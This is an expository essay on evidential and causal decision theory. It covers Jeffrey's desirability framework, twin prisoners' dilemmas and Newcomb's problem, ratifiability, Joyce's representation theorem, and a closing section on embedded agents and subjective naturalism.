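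Here S₁, S₂ and so on can be any incompatible propositions that together cover every case.

Suppose a smoker gives herself a 0.8 chance of a long life if she quits and 0.5 if she continues. A long life is worth 100 to her and a short one 0, and smoking adds 5 to either. Quitting then has desirability 80, and continuing has 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × 5 = 55. If the probability of a long life were the same for both acts, continuing would come out 5 ahead, whatever that probability was.

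Skyrms adds that treating acts as propositions suits decisions made in sequence. Quitting next month is a possible consequence of what the smoker does today. Next month it will be an act she can choose, and the year after that it will be part of the background to other choices. In Jeffrey's theory it is the same proposition throughout, and only its probability changes.

### The twin prisoners' dilemma

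The drawback of this flexibility is that a state can depend on an act for reasons unrelated to the act's effects. Broome illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. You and your twin must each act nice or nasty without communicating, and each of you cares only about your own payoff. Your payoffs are as follows.

| | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| You act nice | 5 | 0 |
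| You act nasty | 7 | 1 |

You know that you and your twin think very much alike. Suppose that, whichever way you act, you think the probability that she acts the same way is 0.9. Then

U(nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

U(nasty) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

If q is the probability that your twin acts as you do, acting nice scores 5q and acting nasty scores 7 − 6q, so acting nice scores higher whenever q is greater than 7/11, or about 0.64. Yet you get more by acting nasty whatever your twin does. If she acts nice, you get 7 instead of 5, and if she acts nasty, you get 1 instead of 0.

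The smoker also got 5 more from continuing whether her life was long or short, but that was a bad argument for smoking because smoking shortens lives. Your act does not affect what your twin does.

Broome thinks situations like this are common. If many people join a union, everyone in the workplace benefits, including those who don't pay the dues. A selfish worker who resembles his colleagues can take his own joining as a sign that many of them will join, so joining may have the higher desirability even though he would save money by staying out. A government faces a similar problem if the public predicts its policy well. Expanding the money supply raises employment if people don't expect it and causes inflation if they do. Leaving the money supply alone changes nothing if people expect that and causes a depression if they don't. Expansion is better whatever people expect, but people will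 probably have expected whatever the government does, and the government prefers no change to inflation.

The government's problem has the same form as Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A being who predicts people's choices very reliably has put $1,000 in one box. It has put $1,000,000 in a second box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Whatever the second box holds, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second, but taking only the second is a sign that the million is there.

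### Evidence mistaken for influence

Causal decision theorists argue that Jeffrey's rule fails to distinguish what an act indicates from what it causes. If you act nice, that is good evidence that your twin will too, but it doesn't cause her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the difference in terms of how probabilities depend on the option. In causal decision theory, this dependence must be causal, not merely evidential.

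The usual remedy is to find propositions K₁, K₂, … that the agent cannot influence, and to weight them by their ordinary probabilities instead of their probabilities given the act. For the twins, these are "she acts nice" and "she acts nasty". If you think you are as likely to act nice as nasty, you also give her acting nice a probability of 0.5. Acting nice is then worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and acting nasty 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4. For any probability r that she acts nice, acting nasty is worth 1 + r more. Causal theorists have proposed several formulas, but Lewis argued that they are all much the same, and even *Choice and Action* (1989), a dissertation written in defence of Jeffrey, accepts his argument.

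Broome notes that a follower of Savage can reach the same conclusion by treating the twin's acts as states, or can decline to apply decision theory on the grounds that it does not cover games. Either way, she does not have to act nice.

### Ratifiability

Jeffrey came to agree that his rule gave the wrong advice in such cases. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* he proposed that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once she supposes that she has finally decided on it.

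Skyrms makes this precise by combining Jeffrey's framework with Savage's states. To test an act, we value it and its rivals using the probabilities of the states given that the agent performs the act being tested. The act is ratifiable if no rival has a higher value.

| Act you suppose you will perform | Probability that your twin acts nice | Value of nice | Value of nasty | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
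| Nice | 0.9 | 4.5 | 6.4 | No |
| Nasty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Yes |

If you expected to act nice, you would think your twin would probably act nice too, and you would want to exploit her by acting nasty. If you expected to act nasty, you would have no reason to change your mind. So only acting nasty is ratifiable, which is the result causal theorists want.

But this test relies on a list of states that the agent cannot influence. Skyrms points out that once she has that list, she can find the best act more simply by weighting the states by their ordinary probabilities. Ratifiability would help Jeffrey more if his own rule came to agree with the causal one by the time the agent had made up her mind, so that nobody needed to list the states. Bas van Fraassen challenged this hope with a prisoners' dilemma between clones. Suppose you have decided to act nasty but think there is a 5 per cent chance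 that you will act nice after all. If you slip, that may be evidence that your clone will slip too. If the probability of a match is still 0.9, the desirabilities are still 4.5 for acting nice and 1.6 for acting nasty, and by Jeffrey's rule you should regret your decision.

Skyrms proves a more general result using a nice demon that always correctly predicts which of two acts you will choose. If it predicted the first, it has arranged for that act to pay 1 and the second to pay nothing. If it predicted the second, that act pays 2 and the first pays nothing. By Jeffrey's rule, the first act is worth 1 and the second 2 as long as you are undecided. But if you settle on the first, you become certain that the demon predicted it, and by the causal rule the second act is then worth 0. Deliberation cannot make the two rules agree here, provided that it changes your conditional probabilities smoothly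 and doesn't leave you open to a set of bets that would lose money whatever happened.

Sometimes no act is ratifiable. Suppose a mean demon predicts your choice correctly. You lose 50 if you choose the first act and the demon predicted it, and 100 if you choose the second and the demon predicted that. Otherwise you lose nothing. Whichever act you expect to choose, you would rather choose the other. The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* objects that rules restricting the choice to ratifiable options often give no advice in the cases they were designed for. Skyrms suggests that someone who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well choose the one with the highest current expected utility.

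Ratifiability has had more success in game theory. Skyrms shows that players who know they will maximise expected utility, and know how they will break ties, must expect to choose ratifiable acts. If they also share the same probabilities and know what everyone will do, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only her own act. In the twins' game, both then act nasty. But Jeffrey gave up ratifiability as a repair to his theory because, as he reports in a note to *Decision*, it failed in certain cases.

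### Defending the evidential verdict

Some philosophers have accepted Jeffrey's original verdict. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel (1986) lists this among the responses to Newcomb's problem, calls it "stonewalling" and sums it up as "Just one box for me, thank you." Broome names Terence Horgan as one philosopher who does not think acting nice is irrational.

Defenders of Jeffrey's rule argue that people who follow it end up richer. If thousands of such twins played the game, those who acted nice would average about 4.5 and those who acted nasty about 1.6. Causal theorists reply that each nice player would have got more by acting nasty, given what her twin did. Both claims are true, and the two sides disagree about which matters to a person making a choice.

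Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation in 1983 by arguing that if you and your twin are both good reasoners, you can expect to reach the same answer, as two bright children do when they work on the same sum. So if reasoning leads you to cooperate, it will lead her to cooperate too.

In *Decision*, Jeffrey replies that we should ask how your probabilities would change as you made up your mind. Suppose the probability of a match is 0.9 whichever way you act, and your probability of acting nasty, given that your twin does, is also 0.9. These numbers imply that you are as likely to act nasty as nice. You cannot keep all of them once you decide, because deciding makes one act more likely than the other. In an ordinary decision you would keep the probabilities of the states given your acts. But you and your twin act alike because of a shared disposition, so here it makes more sense to keep the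 probability of each act given that disposition.

Jeffrey models the disposition as an urn of tickets in unknown proportions. He works the model out for Newcomb's problem, but we can also apply it to the twins. You and your twin each draw a ticket marked "nice" or "nasty" from the same urn and act accordingly. At first you think all proportions equally likely. As you deliberate, you come to think the urn contains mostly one kind of ticket, as if you had seen nine draws all come out the same.

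| Your opinion of the urn | P(twin nice, given you are) | P(twin nice, given you are nasty) | U(nice) | U(nasty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All proportions equally likely | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 3 |
| After nine "nasty" draws | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| After nine "nice" draws | 0.92 | 0.83 | 4.58 | 6 |

At first, nice has the higher desirability. Once you have a good idea what the urn contains, you learn little more about your twin's draw from your own, and nasty has the higher desirability in both cases. Jeffrey makes a similar point about a smoker who suspects that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Initially, the desirability of continuing to smoke is 1.8 lower than that of quitting. But if the smoker knew he had the gene, continuing would be 4.2 higher than quitting, and if he knew he didn't, it would be 4.96 higher.

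Jeffrey thinks that you don't face a decision here, so he doesn't conclude that you should act nasty. The shared disposition already settles how likely you are to act either way, and you are only trying to find out what it is. He compares Newcomb's problem to Escher's staircase, on which every step makes sense but the whole is impossible. If the urn is sure to contain only one kind of ticket, acting nice remains more desirable than acting nasty up to the moment of decision, but Jeffrey finds it hard to believe that such a perfect correlation could occur.

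This saves the rule by excluding the cases where it fails, which is hard to accept in the union and money supply examples. A central bank that meets to set policy is surely deciding something, even if the public can guess the result.

### Valuation and decision

Broome agrees with the causal theorists that you should act nasty. But he thinks that Jeffrey's theory, taken as what he calls a theory of valuation, correctly implies that it would be better for you if you acted nice. If you learned that you were going to act nice, you would be justifiably pleased. Suppose again that you think you are equally likely to act either way. The status quo then has desirability 3.05, the average of 4.5 and 1.6, so news that you will act nice is good and news that you will act nasty is bad. Broome adds that causal decision theory cannot recognise this sense in which acting nice is better.

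Acting nice is better only in the sense that the situations in which you do it are mostly better ones. If your twin is going to act nice, you would lose 2 by changing from nasty to nice.

Broome accepts that the point of valuing things is ultimately to give us reasons for decisions, but he thinks the connection can be indirect. For example, a government may need to work out how good various policies would be for people before it chooses between them. He also wants to interpret the preferences in Harsanyi's theorem as valuations rather than guides to choice. You and your twin would both welcome the news that you will act nice, so a society that respects unanimous preferences should welcome it too, which seems right. If we instead interpret preferences as guides to choice, yours are about your acts and your twin's are about hers. We could then compare only your preferences about pairs of acts,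 and we could no longer say that your acting nasty is better for you.

Newcomb's problem is therefore an objection to using desirability to choose acts, but not to Broome's use of the theory or to Bolker's theorem, which contains no advice about what to do.

### The framework and the rule

Jeffrey's theory has two separable parts. The first is a framework for describing attitudes, in which an agent has probabilities and desirabilities for propositions, and desirabilities are averages. The twins are a problem for the second part, the rule that she should make true whichever available proposition has the highest desirability.

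The causal rule can use the same framework, taking the desirabilities of "I act nice and she acts nice" and so on from Jeffrey's theory and replacing only the weights. *Decision* includes the version Jeffrey likes best, which he attributes to Skyrms. It values an act by its expected desirability over various causal hypotheses. A contributor to the LessWrong forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* also notes that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework can accommodate causal theories such as Joyce's or Bradley's. Joyce goes further, arguing that every adequate decision theory, including the causal one, needs Jeffrey's account of desire. He had already given both rules a common foundation in his 1999 book, *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*.

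The same distinction helps in assessing Jeffrey's claim that his theory is free of causal notions, which is the subject of Patrick Maher's "Causality in the Logic of Decision" (1987). The framework seems to be free of them, since an agent can prefer to learn one thing rather than another without any opinion about causes, and none of Bolker's axioms mentions causes. But the rule applies only to propositions that the agent can make true if she pleases, and Skyrms observes that identifying these takes causal judgment. Causal decision theory requires a second causal judgment, about what the agent cannot influence.

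Jeffrey later explained such judgments in terms of probability. In *Decision*, an agent treats one thing as a cause of another if it makes the other more likely, and if her probabilities for the effect given the cause and given its absence would stay the same if her probability for the cause changed. On this account she needs no separate concept of causation, but a single probability function no longer describes all her relevant beliefs, because we also have to know how she expects her probabilities to change.

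Separating the framework from the rule makes the non-uniqueness of probabilities more serious. Exchanging probability for desirability never changes which act is best by Jeffrey's rule, but it can change which is best by the causal rule. The following example is not from any of these writers. A trader can take her stall to a fair, gaining 6 if it is dry and losing 4 if it rains, or stay at home, which has value −1 in any weather. She cannot affect the weather, and she thinks all four combinations of act and weather are equally likely. The status quo therefore has desirability 0, and we can exchange with c = 0.2.

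| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, and it is dry | 0.25 | 6 | 0.55 | 2.73 |
| Go, and it rains | 0.25 | −4 | 0.05 | −20 |
| Stay, and it is dry | 0.25 | −1 | 0.20 | −1.25 |
| Stay, and it rains | 0.25 | −1 | 0.20 | −1.25 |

Under Jeffrey's rule, going is better than staying at home on both descriptions. The values are 1 and −1 on the first, and 0.83 and −1.25 on the second. Under the causal rule, going is also worth 1 on the first description. On the second, the total probability of dry weather is 0.75, so going is worth 0.75 × 2.73 − 0.25 × 20 ≈ −2.95, and under this rule she should stay at home.

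The exchange cannot change the causal verdict about the twins, because it preserves the order of nasty and nice for each thing your twin might do. But when neither act is better in every state, a causal theorist may need to know the agent's actual probabilities to advise her. The trader's probabilities would be settled if she also thought that her going to the fair is no evidence about the weather, because c would then have to be 0.

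## Joyce's second theorem: one foundation for evidential and causal rules

The trader's case shows that a causal theorist cannot just take over Bolker's theorem, because two probability–desirability pairs that fit the same preferences can lead to different causal advice. Evidential decision theory, which recommends Jeffrey's rule, therefore had a suitable representation theorem, while causal decision theory had no comparable one. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, reports that the philosopher Ellery Eells raised this as an objection to Skyrms's causal theory, because without a theorem nothing guarantees that the theory applies widely. Joyce calls the lack of a theorem the main weakness in the foundations of causal theory.

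### Borrowing from Savage and Fishburn

The easiest way to get a causal theorem is to borrow an existing one and add conditions about causation. Gibbard (1986), in *A Characterization of Decision Matrices that Yield Instrumental Expected Utility*, studied when a decision table yields the causal kind of expected utility that Robert Stalnaker had proposed in 1972. Joyce uses a longer version from 1984, in which Gibbard adds two conditions to Savage's axioms:

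- Given any state, the agent is certain what each act would bring about, as far as she cares.
- She is certain that her act would make no difference to which state obtains.

If the walker's umbrella might blow inside out, "it rains" fails the condition about outcomes, because rain does not settle whether she would stay dry. She needs more detailed states, such as "it rains and the umbrella would hold". When both conditions are met, the value Savage's theory gives an act equals its efficacy value, its value judged by what it causes.

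Joyce objects to Savage's theorem rather than to Gibbard's conditions. The theorem still requires constant acts, and it deals badly with "small worlds", simplified decision problems that leave out some of what the agent cares about.

Armendt starts from Fishburn's theory, in which an agent's preferences are conditional on hypotheses. You might be glad to have medical insurance, on the hypothesis that you are in hospital, and much less glad to be in hospital, on the hypothesis that you are insured. Both involve being insured and in hospital, so a preference for A on the hypothesis B is not always a preference for "A and B". The value of an act is the average of its values on different hypotheses, weighted by the probabilities of those hypotheses.

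Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90 per cent of the time, and you think the second box is as likely to be full as empty. Taking both boxes is worth 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000. On the hypothesis that you take both, the second box has only a 10 per cent chance of being full, so taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. Armendt treats a drop like this as a sign that Jeffrey's rule may go wrong.

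He then looks for states that remove the difference. On the hypothesis that the second box is empty, taking both boxes is worth 1,000, and adding the hypothesis that you take both does not change that value. On the hypothesis that the box is full, taking both is worth 1,001,000, with or without the added hypothesis. If the states pass this test and the consequences are detailed enough, his theorem gives the causal rule, which weights the states by their ordinary probabilities.

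Joyce finds it hard to see where causation comes into this test. Armendt thinks that passing it often, but not necessarily always, reflects the agent's causal beliefs. A case that neither of them discusses suggests an answer. Suppose someone who believes that smoking causes cancer considers the states "I get cancer" and "I do not get cancer". On the hypothesis that she does not get cancer, smoking still looks risky to her, because not smoking may be the only reason she escapes it. If we add the hypothesis that she smokes, the risk disappears. Her preference has changed, so these states fail the test, as they should. But smoking looks risky on the hypothesis of no cancer only because she is considering what it would cause, so the test relies on causal judgments that her conditional preferences already contain.

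Joyce's more serious objection is that Fishburn's axioms require mitigators, as we saw with the asteroid strike. Armendt admits that the axiom that requires them is a fairly strong condition. Armendt also has the agent rank lotteries over propositions, which we can imagine a powerful genie running, so Jeffrey's objection to gambles applies to his theorem too.

### Belief and desire under a supposition

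In chapter 7 of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce builds instead on his own version of Bolker's theorem, which uses comparative confidence to make the probabilities unique. He makes both the confidence ranking and the preference ranking relative to a supposition. To suppose C is to adopt, for the sake of argument, beliefs on which C is certain. The walker may think she is more likely to stay dry supposing she takes her umbrella than supposing she leaves it. She may also prefer a swim supposing the day is hot to a swim supposing it is cold.

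P(X ‖ C) is the probability of X on the supposition that C, and U(X ‖ C) is the desirability of X on that supposition. The suppositions include all the agent's possible acts, so she can compare the value of A supposing that she does A with the value of B supposing that she does B.

Joyce requires the probabilities to meet three conditions:

- For each supposition C, the numbers P(X ‖ C) obey the ordinary laws of probability.
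- P(C ‖ C) = 1.
- P(X ‖ C) is at least P(X and C).

The last condition means that supposing C never lowers the probability of a case in which C is true. Supposing C moves probability away from cases in which C is false, but the condition does not fix how that probability is divided among the cases in which C is true. To see how much this leaves open, suppose again that you are as likely to act nice as nasty and that your twin matches you with probability 0.9.

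| You | Your twin | Ordinary probability | Supposing you act nice, as evidence | Supposing you act nice, as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Nice | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Nice | Nasty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Nasty | Nice | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasty | Nasty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

If you treat the supposition as evidence, you keep the two cases where you act nice and scale up their probabilities in proportion. If you treat it as a cause, you change your own act in each case and leave your twin's unchanged. The 0.45 for "both nasty" then moves to "you nice, your twin nasty", and the 0.05 for "you nasty, your twin nice" moves to "both nice". Philosophers call this second procedure imaging, and Joyce chose his axioms to allow it.

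The desirability of X on the supposition that C is

U(X ‖ C) = the sum over W of [P(W and X ‖ C) / P(X ‖ C)] × u(W).

Here each W is one of the most specific outcomes in the decision problem, a combination of an act and a state, and u(W) is how much the agent likes it. A supposition changes the weights but not u(W), because it changes what the agent expects, not what the agent fundamentally wants. For the twins, the formula gives the same values as before: 4.5 for acting nice and 1.6 for acting nasty under evidential supposition, and 2.5 and 4 under causal supposition.

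Joyce proves that if the two rankings satisfy his seven axioms, they are represented by exactly one P and, once a zero and unit are chosen for all the suppositions together, exactly one U of this form. The agent's confidence ranking settles the probabilities, so a causal theorist no longer has to choose between pairs of P and U that give different advice.

### Putting the suppositions on one scale

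Joyce assumes in his proof that the same laws of rationality apply to an agent whether or not she is supposing something. His earlier theorem therefore applies to her rankings under each supposition, and gives each one a single probability function and a desirability scale with its own zero and unit. He then has to convert these scales to a common one.

We can do this by finding two points that match, as we would to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose we have measured your desirabilities for acting nice on a scale from 0 to 5, and those for acting nasty on another scale, from 0 to 60. You are indifferent between a prospect at 4 on the nice scale and one at 30 on the nasty scale, and also between prospects at 2 and 10. A difference of 20 on the nasty scale therefore equals a difference of 2 on the nice scale, so we convert nasty numbers by dividing by 10 and adding 1. The ends of the nasty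 scale become 1 and 7, which are the payoffs for acting nasty.

The matching points exist because the algebra is atomless, so your desirabilities under each supposition fill an interval. For the conversion to work everywhere, your preferences must also agree with your confidence across suppositions. Suppose you like a good prospect under C exactly as much as a good prospect under D, and likewise for two bad prospects, which are equally likely. If you prefer "good or bad" under C to "good or bad" under D, you must think the good prospect under C is more likely than the one under D. This requirement extends Joyce's principle of Coherence to pairs of suppositions.

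Two suppositions may have no matching points, because everything that could happen under one is better than anything that could happen under the other. Joyce then needs a chain of further suppositions whose intervals overlap, and he assumes that one always exists. This is much weaker than requiring mitigators, because nothing has to make the asteroid strike as welcome as the thousand years of peace, as long as intermediate suppositions connect them. His proof depends on this assumption. He admits that rankings could have a representation of this kind without satisfying it, but thinks such a representation would be very odd.

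### One condition for each rule

We get the evidential rule by adding a condition on the confidence ranking. In its simplest form, the condition is that, for any C the agent thinks has some chance of being true, she thinks X at least as likely as Y, supposing C, exactly when she thinks "C and X" at least as likely as "C and Y". Only one probability function fits an atomless ranking of this kind, and the ordinary conditional probability fits it, so P(X ‖ C) is the probability of X given C, and U(A ‖ A) is Jeffrey's desirability for A.

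For the causal rule, Joyce's condition uses conditionals of the form "if C were true, X would be true". Suppose that for every C and X, either this conditional or "if C were true, X would be false" is true. Then the agent must think X on the supposition that C at least as likely as Y on the supposition that D exactly when she thinks "if C were true, X would be true" at least as likely as "if D were true, Y would be true". U(A ‖ A) is then the efficacy value of A.

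You cannot satisfy both conditions in the twins' case. Your act has no effect on your twin, so "if I acted nice, she would act nice" and "if I acted nasty, she would act nice" are each true exactly when she acts nice. The causal condition therefore requires her to be equally likely to act nice whichever act you suppose, but evidential supposition makes the probability 0.9 if you suppose you act nice and 0.1 if you suppose you act nasty. Causal supposition violates the evidential condition because, supposing you act nice, it makes her as likely to act nasty as nice, although "we both act nice" is nine times as likely as "I act nice and she acts nasty".

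Joyce concludes that evidential and causal decision theory both take the value of anything to be its value as news, but disagree about the beliefs from which an agent should judge that value. He grants that his theorem adds nothing to standard evidential theory, because with ordinary conditional probabilities U(X ‖ C) is just the desirability of "X and C". But the theorem does help with acts the agent has already ruled out.

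### When the agent has made up her mind

Suppose the walker gives probability 0.5 to taking her umbrella (desirability 5), 0.25 to staying at home (4.5) and 0.25 to going out without it (4). T then has desirability 4.625. Once she is certain that she will take the umbrella, T has the same desirability as taking it, 5. The options she has rejected then have probability 0, so, as we saw, their desirability is undefined.

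Joyce names the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn among the critics who noticed such problems. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that no decision theory should contain probabilities for the agent's own acts, since she chooses the act she likes best however probable it is. This would prevent the difficulty, but Spohn must then also give up overall probabilities for anything that depends on her act, because they can reveal the probability of the act itself. Suppose the smoker gives a long life a probability of 0.8 if she quits and 0.5 if she continues. If her overall probability for a long life is 0.65, her probability for quitting must be 0.5. Spohn also accepts that "I quit or I continue" would have no expected utility, so Jeffrey's status quo would disappear.

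*A note on the kinematics of preference* (Jeffrey 1977) gave the reply described earlier, which compares the walker's desirabilities before and after she decides. The desirability of her status quo has risen from 4.625 to 5, so she can say that deciding on the umbrella has made her better off. Joyce objected that she can compare the options she has rejected only by reporting what she used to think.

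Her earlier view may also be out of date. Suppose that after deciding, she hears a forecast that lowers her probability for rain from 0.6 to 0.52. Going out without the umbrella would now be worth 0.48 × 10 = 4.8, which is better than staying at home but still worse than taking the umbrella. Before she decided, she preferred staying at home to going out without the umbrella.

The Rényi–Popper measures that Joyce uses as a repair treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. They still obey the multiplication rule

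P(X and Y ‖ C) = P(X ‖ C) × P(Y ‖ X and C),

which involves no division. The walker can therefore give rain a probability of 0.52 on the supposition that she goes out without her umbrella, although she is sure that she won't. Her unconditional probabilities no longer determine this number, so it has to come from her confidence on that supposition, which Joyce's theorem includes and Bolker's does not. Armendt's theorem also provides probabilities conditional on propositions of probability zero.

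These values still measure news, not effects. Someone certain that she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem thinks the second box has a 0.1 chance of being full, and expects 101,000. She can now say that taking only the second box would be better news, worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000. But if she had taken only that box, her expected winnings would have been 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000, which is 1,000 less than she expects from taking both. Joyce warns that Rényi–Popper measures do not capture thoughts of the form "if only I had done A", which require causal supposition.

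### What remains to be settled

The theorem makes strong assumptions about the agent. For every supposition, she must have complete rankings of an atomless algebra by preference and by confidence, and she must also compare propositions across suppositions. Joyce assumes completeness to simplify the proof and says that a full account should ultimately do without it.

She must also care about something under every supposition. The trader as we described her does not, because she values staying at home at −1 whatever happens. If we add that she would like a friend to call while she is at home, the theorem can apply to her. The requirement seems to come from the method of matching scales rather than from rationality, since a single indifference would be enough to place "stay at home" on the scale for going to the fair.

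It is debatable how much causal theory needed such a theorem. Spohn argues that theorists can use probability and utility meaningfully without defining them in terms of preferences, just as physicists can use theoretical terms without defining them by observations. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, go further and argue that such theorems can neither establish what degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify maximising expected utility. If they are right, the lack of a theorem was never a strong objection to causal theory, and Joyce's result gives neither rule much support, though it still shows that both rules can be stated precisely within one consistent framework.

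The theorem also leaves open which kind of supposition to use when choosing. If you act nice because you suppose evidentially, and someone else in your position acts nasty because she supposes causally, you can both satisfy all seven axioms. You disagree about whether the probability that your twin acts nice is 0.9 or 0.5, and settling that requires the arguments about Newcomb's problem.

Causal theorists also have to say more about what causal supposition is. If nobody will toss a fair coin, it is natural to deny both that it would land heads if tossed and that it would land tails. Joyce's weaker condition for such cases compares what would happen under one supposition with what might happen under another. You are certain both that the coin might land heads if tossed and that it is false that it would, so the condition allows any probability for heads on the supposition of a toss. Joyce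 leaves causal theorists to add any further requirements their account of causation supports. The paper *Tenable conditionals* favours identifying the probability of X under a causal supposition with the chance one expects X to have given that supposition, which for the coin is one half.

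## Agents that are part of the world they model

Joyce's theorem and Bolker's both describe an agent who has opinions about her own acts as well as about the rest of the world. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, posted in February 2025, Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein argue that this makes Jeffrey's framework a better starting point than Savage's for describing an agent who is part of the world she models. Herrmann had already worked out much of the argument in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023).

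### Richness and austerity

A standard artificial intelligence textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Such an agent can be described as a function from what it perceives to what it does. Demski and Scott Garrabrant call it dualistic, because it stands outside its environment and needs no beliefs about itself. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is an extreme case. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, but no computer could fully carry out AIXI's own calculations, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. An embedded agent is part of its environment, so its computation might itself change that environment, for example by warming the room.

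Subjective naturalism makes two demands on a model of such an agent:

- Richness: the model includes every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about herself.
- Austerity: the model includes only what the agent thinks is possible, so she never has to rank anything she is certain cannot happen.

The view is subjective because both demands depend on what the agent believes, whether or not she is right. The model should include propositions about angels if she believes in them, and leave them out if she is certain there are none.

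Savage's model fails the first demand because his agent has probabilities for states but none for her own acts. The ranking of acts determines which one she would choose from any list, but the model does not represent how she comes to believe that those acts are available. The model fails the second demand because the rectangular field includes acts she thinks impossible, such as one that makes a coin toss decide whether there is a nuclear war. Herrmann adds that the two failures are connected, because the agent would have to change her views about what causes wars to take this act seriously. A model that leaves out this change is not rich enough, and one that includes it is not austere.

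In Jeffrey's framework, "I take my umbrella" belongs to the same algebra as "it rains", and so can "at noon I will be 90 per cent confident of rain". Philosophers need propositions about the agent's own beliefs to state the principle of reflection. According to this principle, your probability for rain now, given that your probability at noon will be r, should be r. If you think your probability at noon is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2, your probability now should therefore be 0.55.

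The framework is austere because the algebra needs to contain only logical combinations of its members, and every proposition in it except F has positive probability. Propositions keep their own probabilities, so independence can fail. For example, Herrmann would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather next week, but he prefers "war or fine weather" to "war or a billion dollars", because the billion is so unlikely that if the second proposition were true, there would almost certainly be war.

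### Stretching Savage's states

A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that Savage's model can be rich if we interpret its terms broadly. On this reading, a state can be whatever combines with an act to produce a consequence, so it could include facts about the agent as well as the outside world.

In the example of the walker with the umbrella, Savage's model had two states, rain and no rain, and three outcomes, which gave nine functions from states to outcomes. If the states also specify whether she takes the umbrella, there are four states and 81 functions. But each of these states already determines what her stroll will be like, so only one of the 81 functions gives every state the outcome she expects in it. Another gives her a miserable wet stroll in the state where she has the umbrella and the weather is dry. Adding her choice to the states makes the model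 richer but much less austere, unless the agent ranks events instead of functions, as in Samet and Schmeidler's model.

The same commenter asks whether Jeffrey's framework demands more of the agent than Savage's does, since she must rank a highly structured set of objects. It demands less in the walker's case, where the four combinations of act and weather yield 15 propositions, not counting F, all of which she thinks possible. But Bolker's theorem also needs an atomless algebra, so although the agent ranks only propositions, she must rank infinitely many of them. The commenter is right that this is a lot to ask.

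One commenter on the post suggests reducing this burden by weakening the axioms, for example to allow gaps in the ranking, while keeping propositions as the objects of preference. Someone else wants a theory of agents who have circular preferences and then change themselves to become consistent. The first commenter knows of no work on this in Jeffrey's framework, apart from work on combining several people's preferences. Another commenter would drop the representation theorem and assume the laws of probability and Jeffrey's rule. That requires no infinite ranking, but it gives up the attempt to derive the agent's beliefs and desires from her preferences.

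### Things that are certain not to happen

Austerity also makes it harder to think about what would have happened. Suppose you enter one of two rooms, find it empty, and then learn that the other contained $100. You might say that you should have chosen the other room, although you are now certain that you did not. According to the reply under the post, this is a lesson about the future. If you will face similar pairs of rooms, and the money tends to be on the same side, you have learned which room to choose next time. The reply acknowledges that this does not explain every useful counterfactual.

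Two puzzles are harder to explain in this way. In transparent Newcomb, you can see into both boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor predicted that you would take just that box on seeing the money there. If you see the million, you are certain that it is there, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. But if you would take both, a reliable predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so you get only $1,000. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. After tails, paying just costs you $100.

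Some theorists favour updateless decision theory, on which you should follow the policy that looked best before you saw the boxes or the coin. This means giving weight to possibilities that you now know are not actual, which an austere model no longer includes. A commenter suggests that an austere agent would get only $1,000 in her first transparent Newcomb problem and would then adopt a better policy for later ones. That would not help an agent who faces the problem only once.

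Jeffrey's algebra is not responsible for all of this. Before the toss, it can contain the proposition "I will pay if the coin lands tails", and you can rank that above "I will refuse". The dispute is about whether you should still act on that ranking once you know that the coin landed tails, and ordinary updating on evidence already implies that you should not.

The definition of austerity also combines two demands. The weaker is that a theory should not force an agent to rank what she thinks impossible, and Jeffrey's objection to gambles supports it. The stronger is that the model should not include such things at all. Joyce's Rényi–Popper measures violate the stronger demand because they let the walker compare options she has already rejected. But she isn't forced to compare them, so Jeffrey's objection gives us no reason to accept that demand.

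### "Today the money is in envelope 1"

A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* illustrates a difficulty with richness using an imagined seven-day experiment. Each day you wake and choose one of two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then lose all memory of your choice. On the first day the money is in a random envelope. On every later day it is in the one you did not choose the day before. You have no way to randomise, so we can suppose you choose the same envelope every day.

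If you always give envelope 1 a probability of 0.5 and always choose it, you expect to win $350 over the week. But you can win only on the first day, so you win $50 on average. If you instead decide that the money is probably in envelope 2, you will choose envelope 2 every day, and the money will then be in envelope 1 on at least six of the seven days. The commenter concludes that no probability for "today the money is in envelope 1" is coherent, and that the sentence does not express a well-defined proposition, since it can be true on one day and false on another in the same run.

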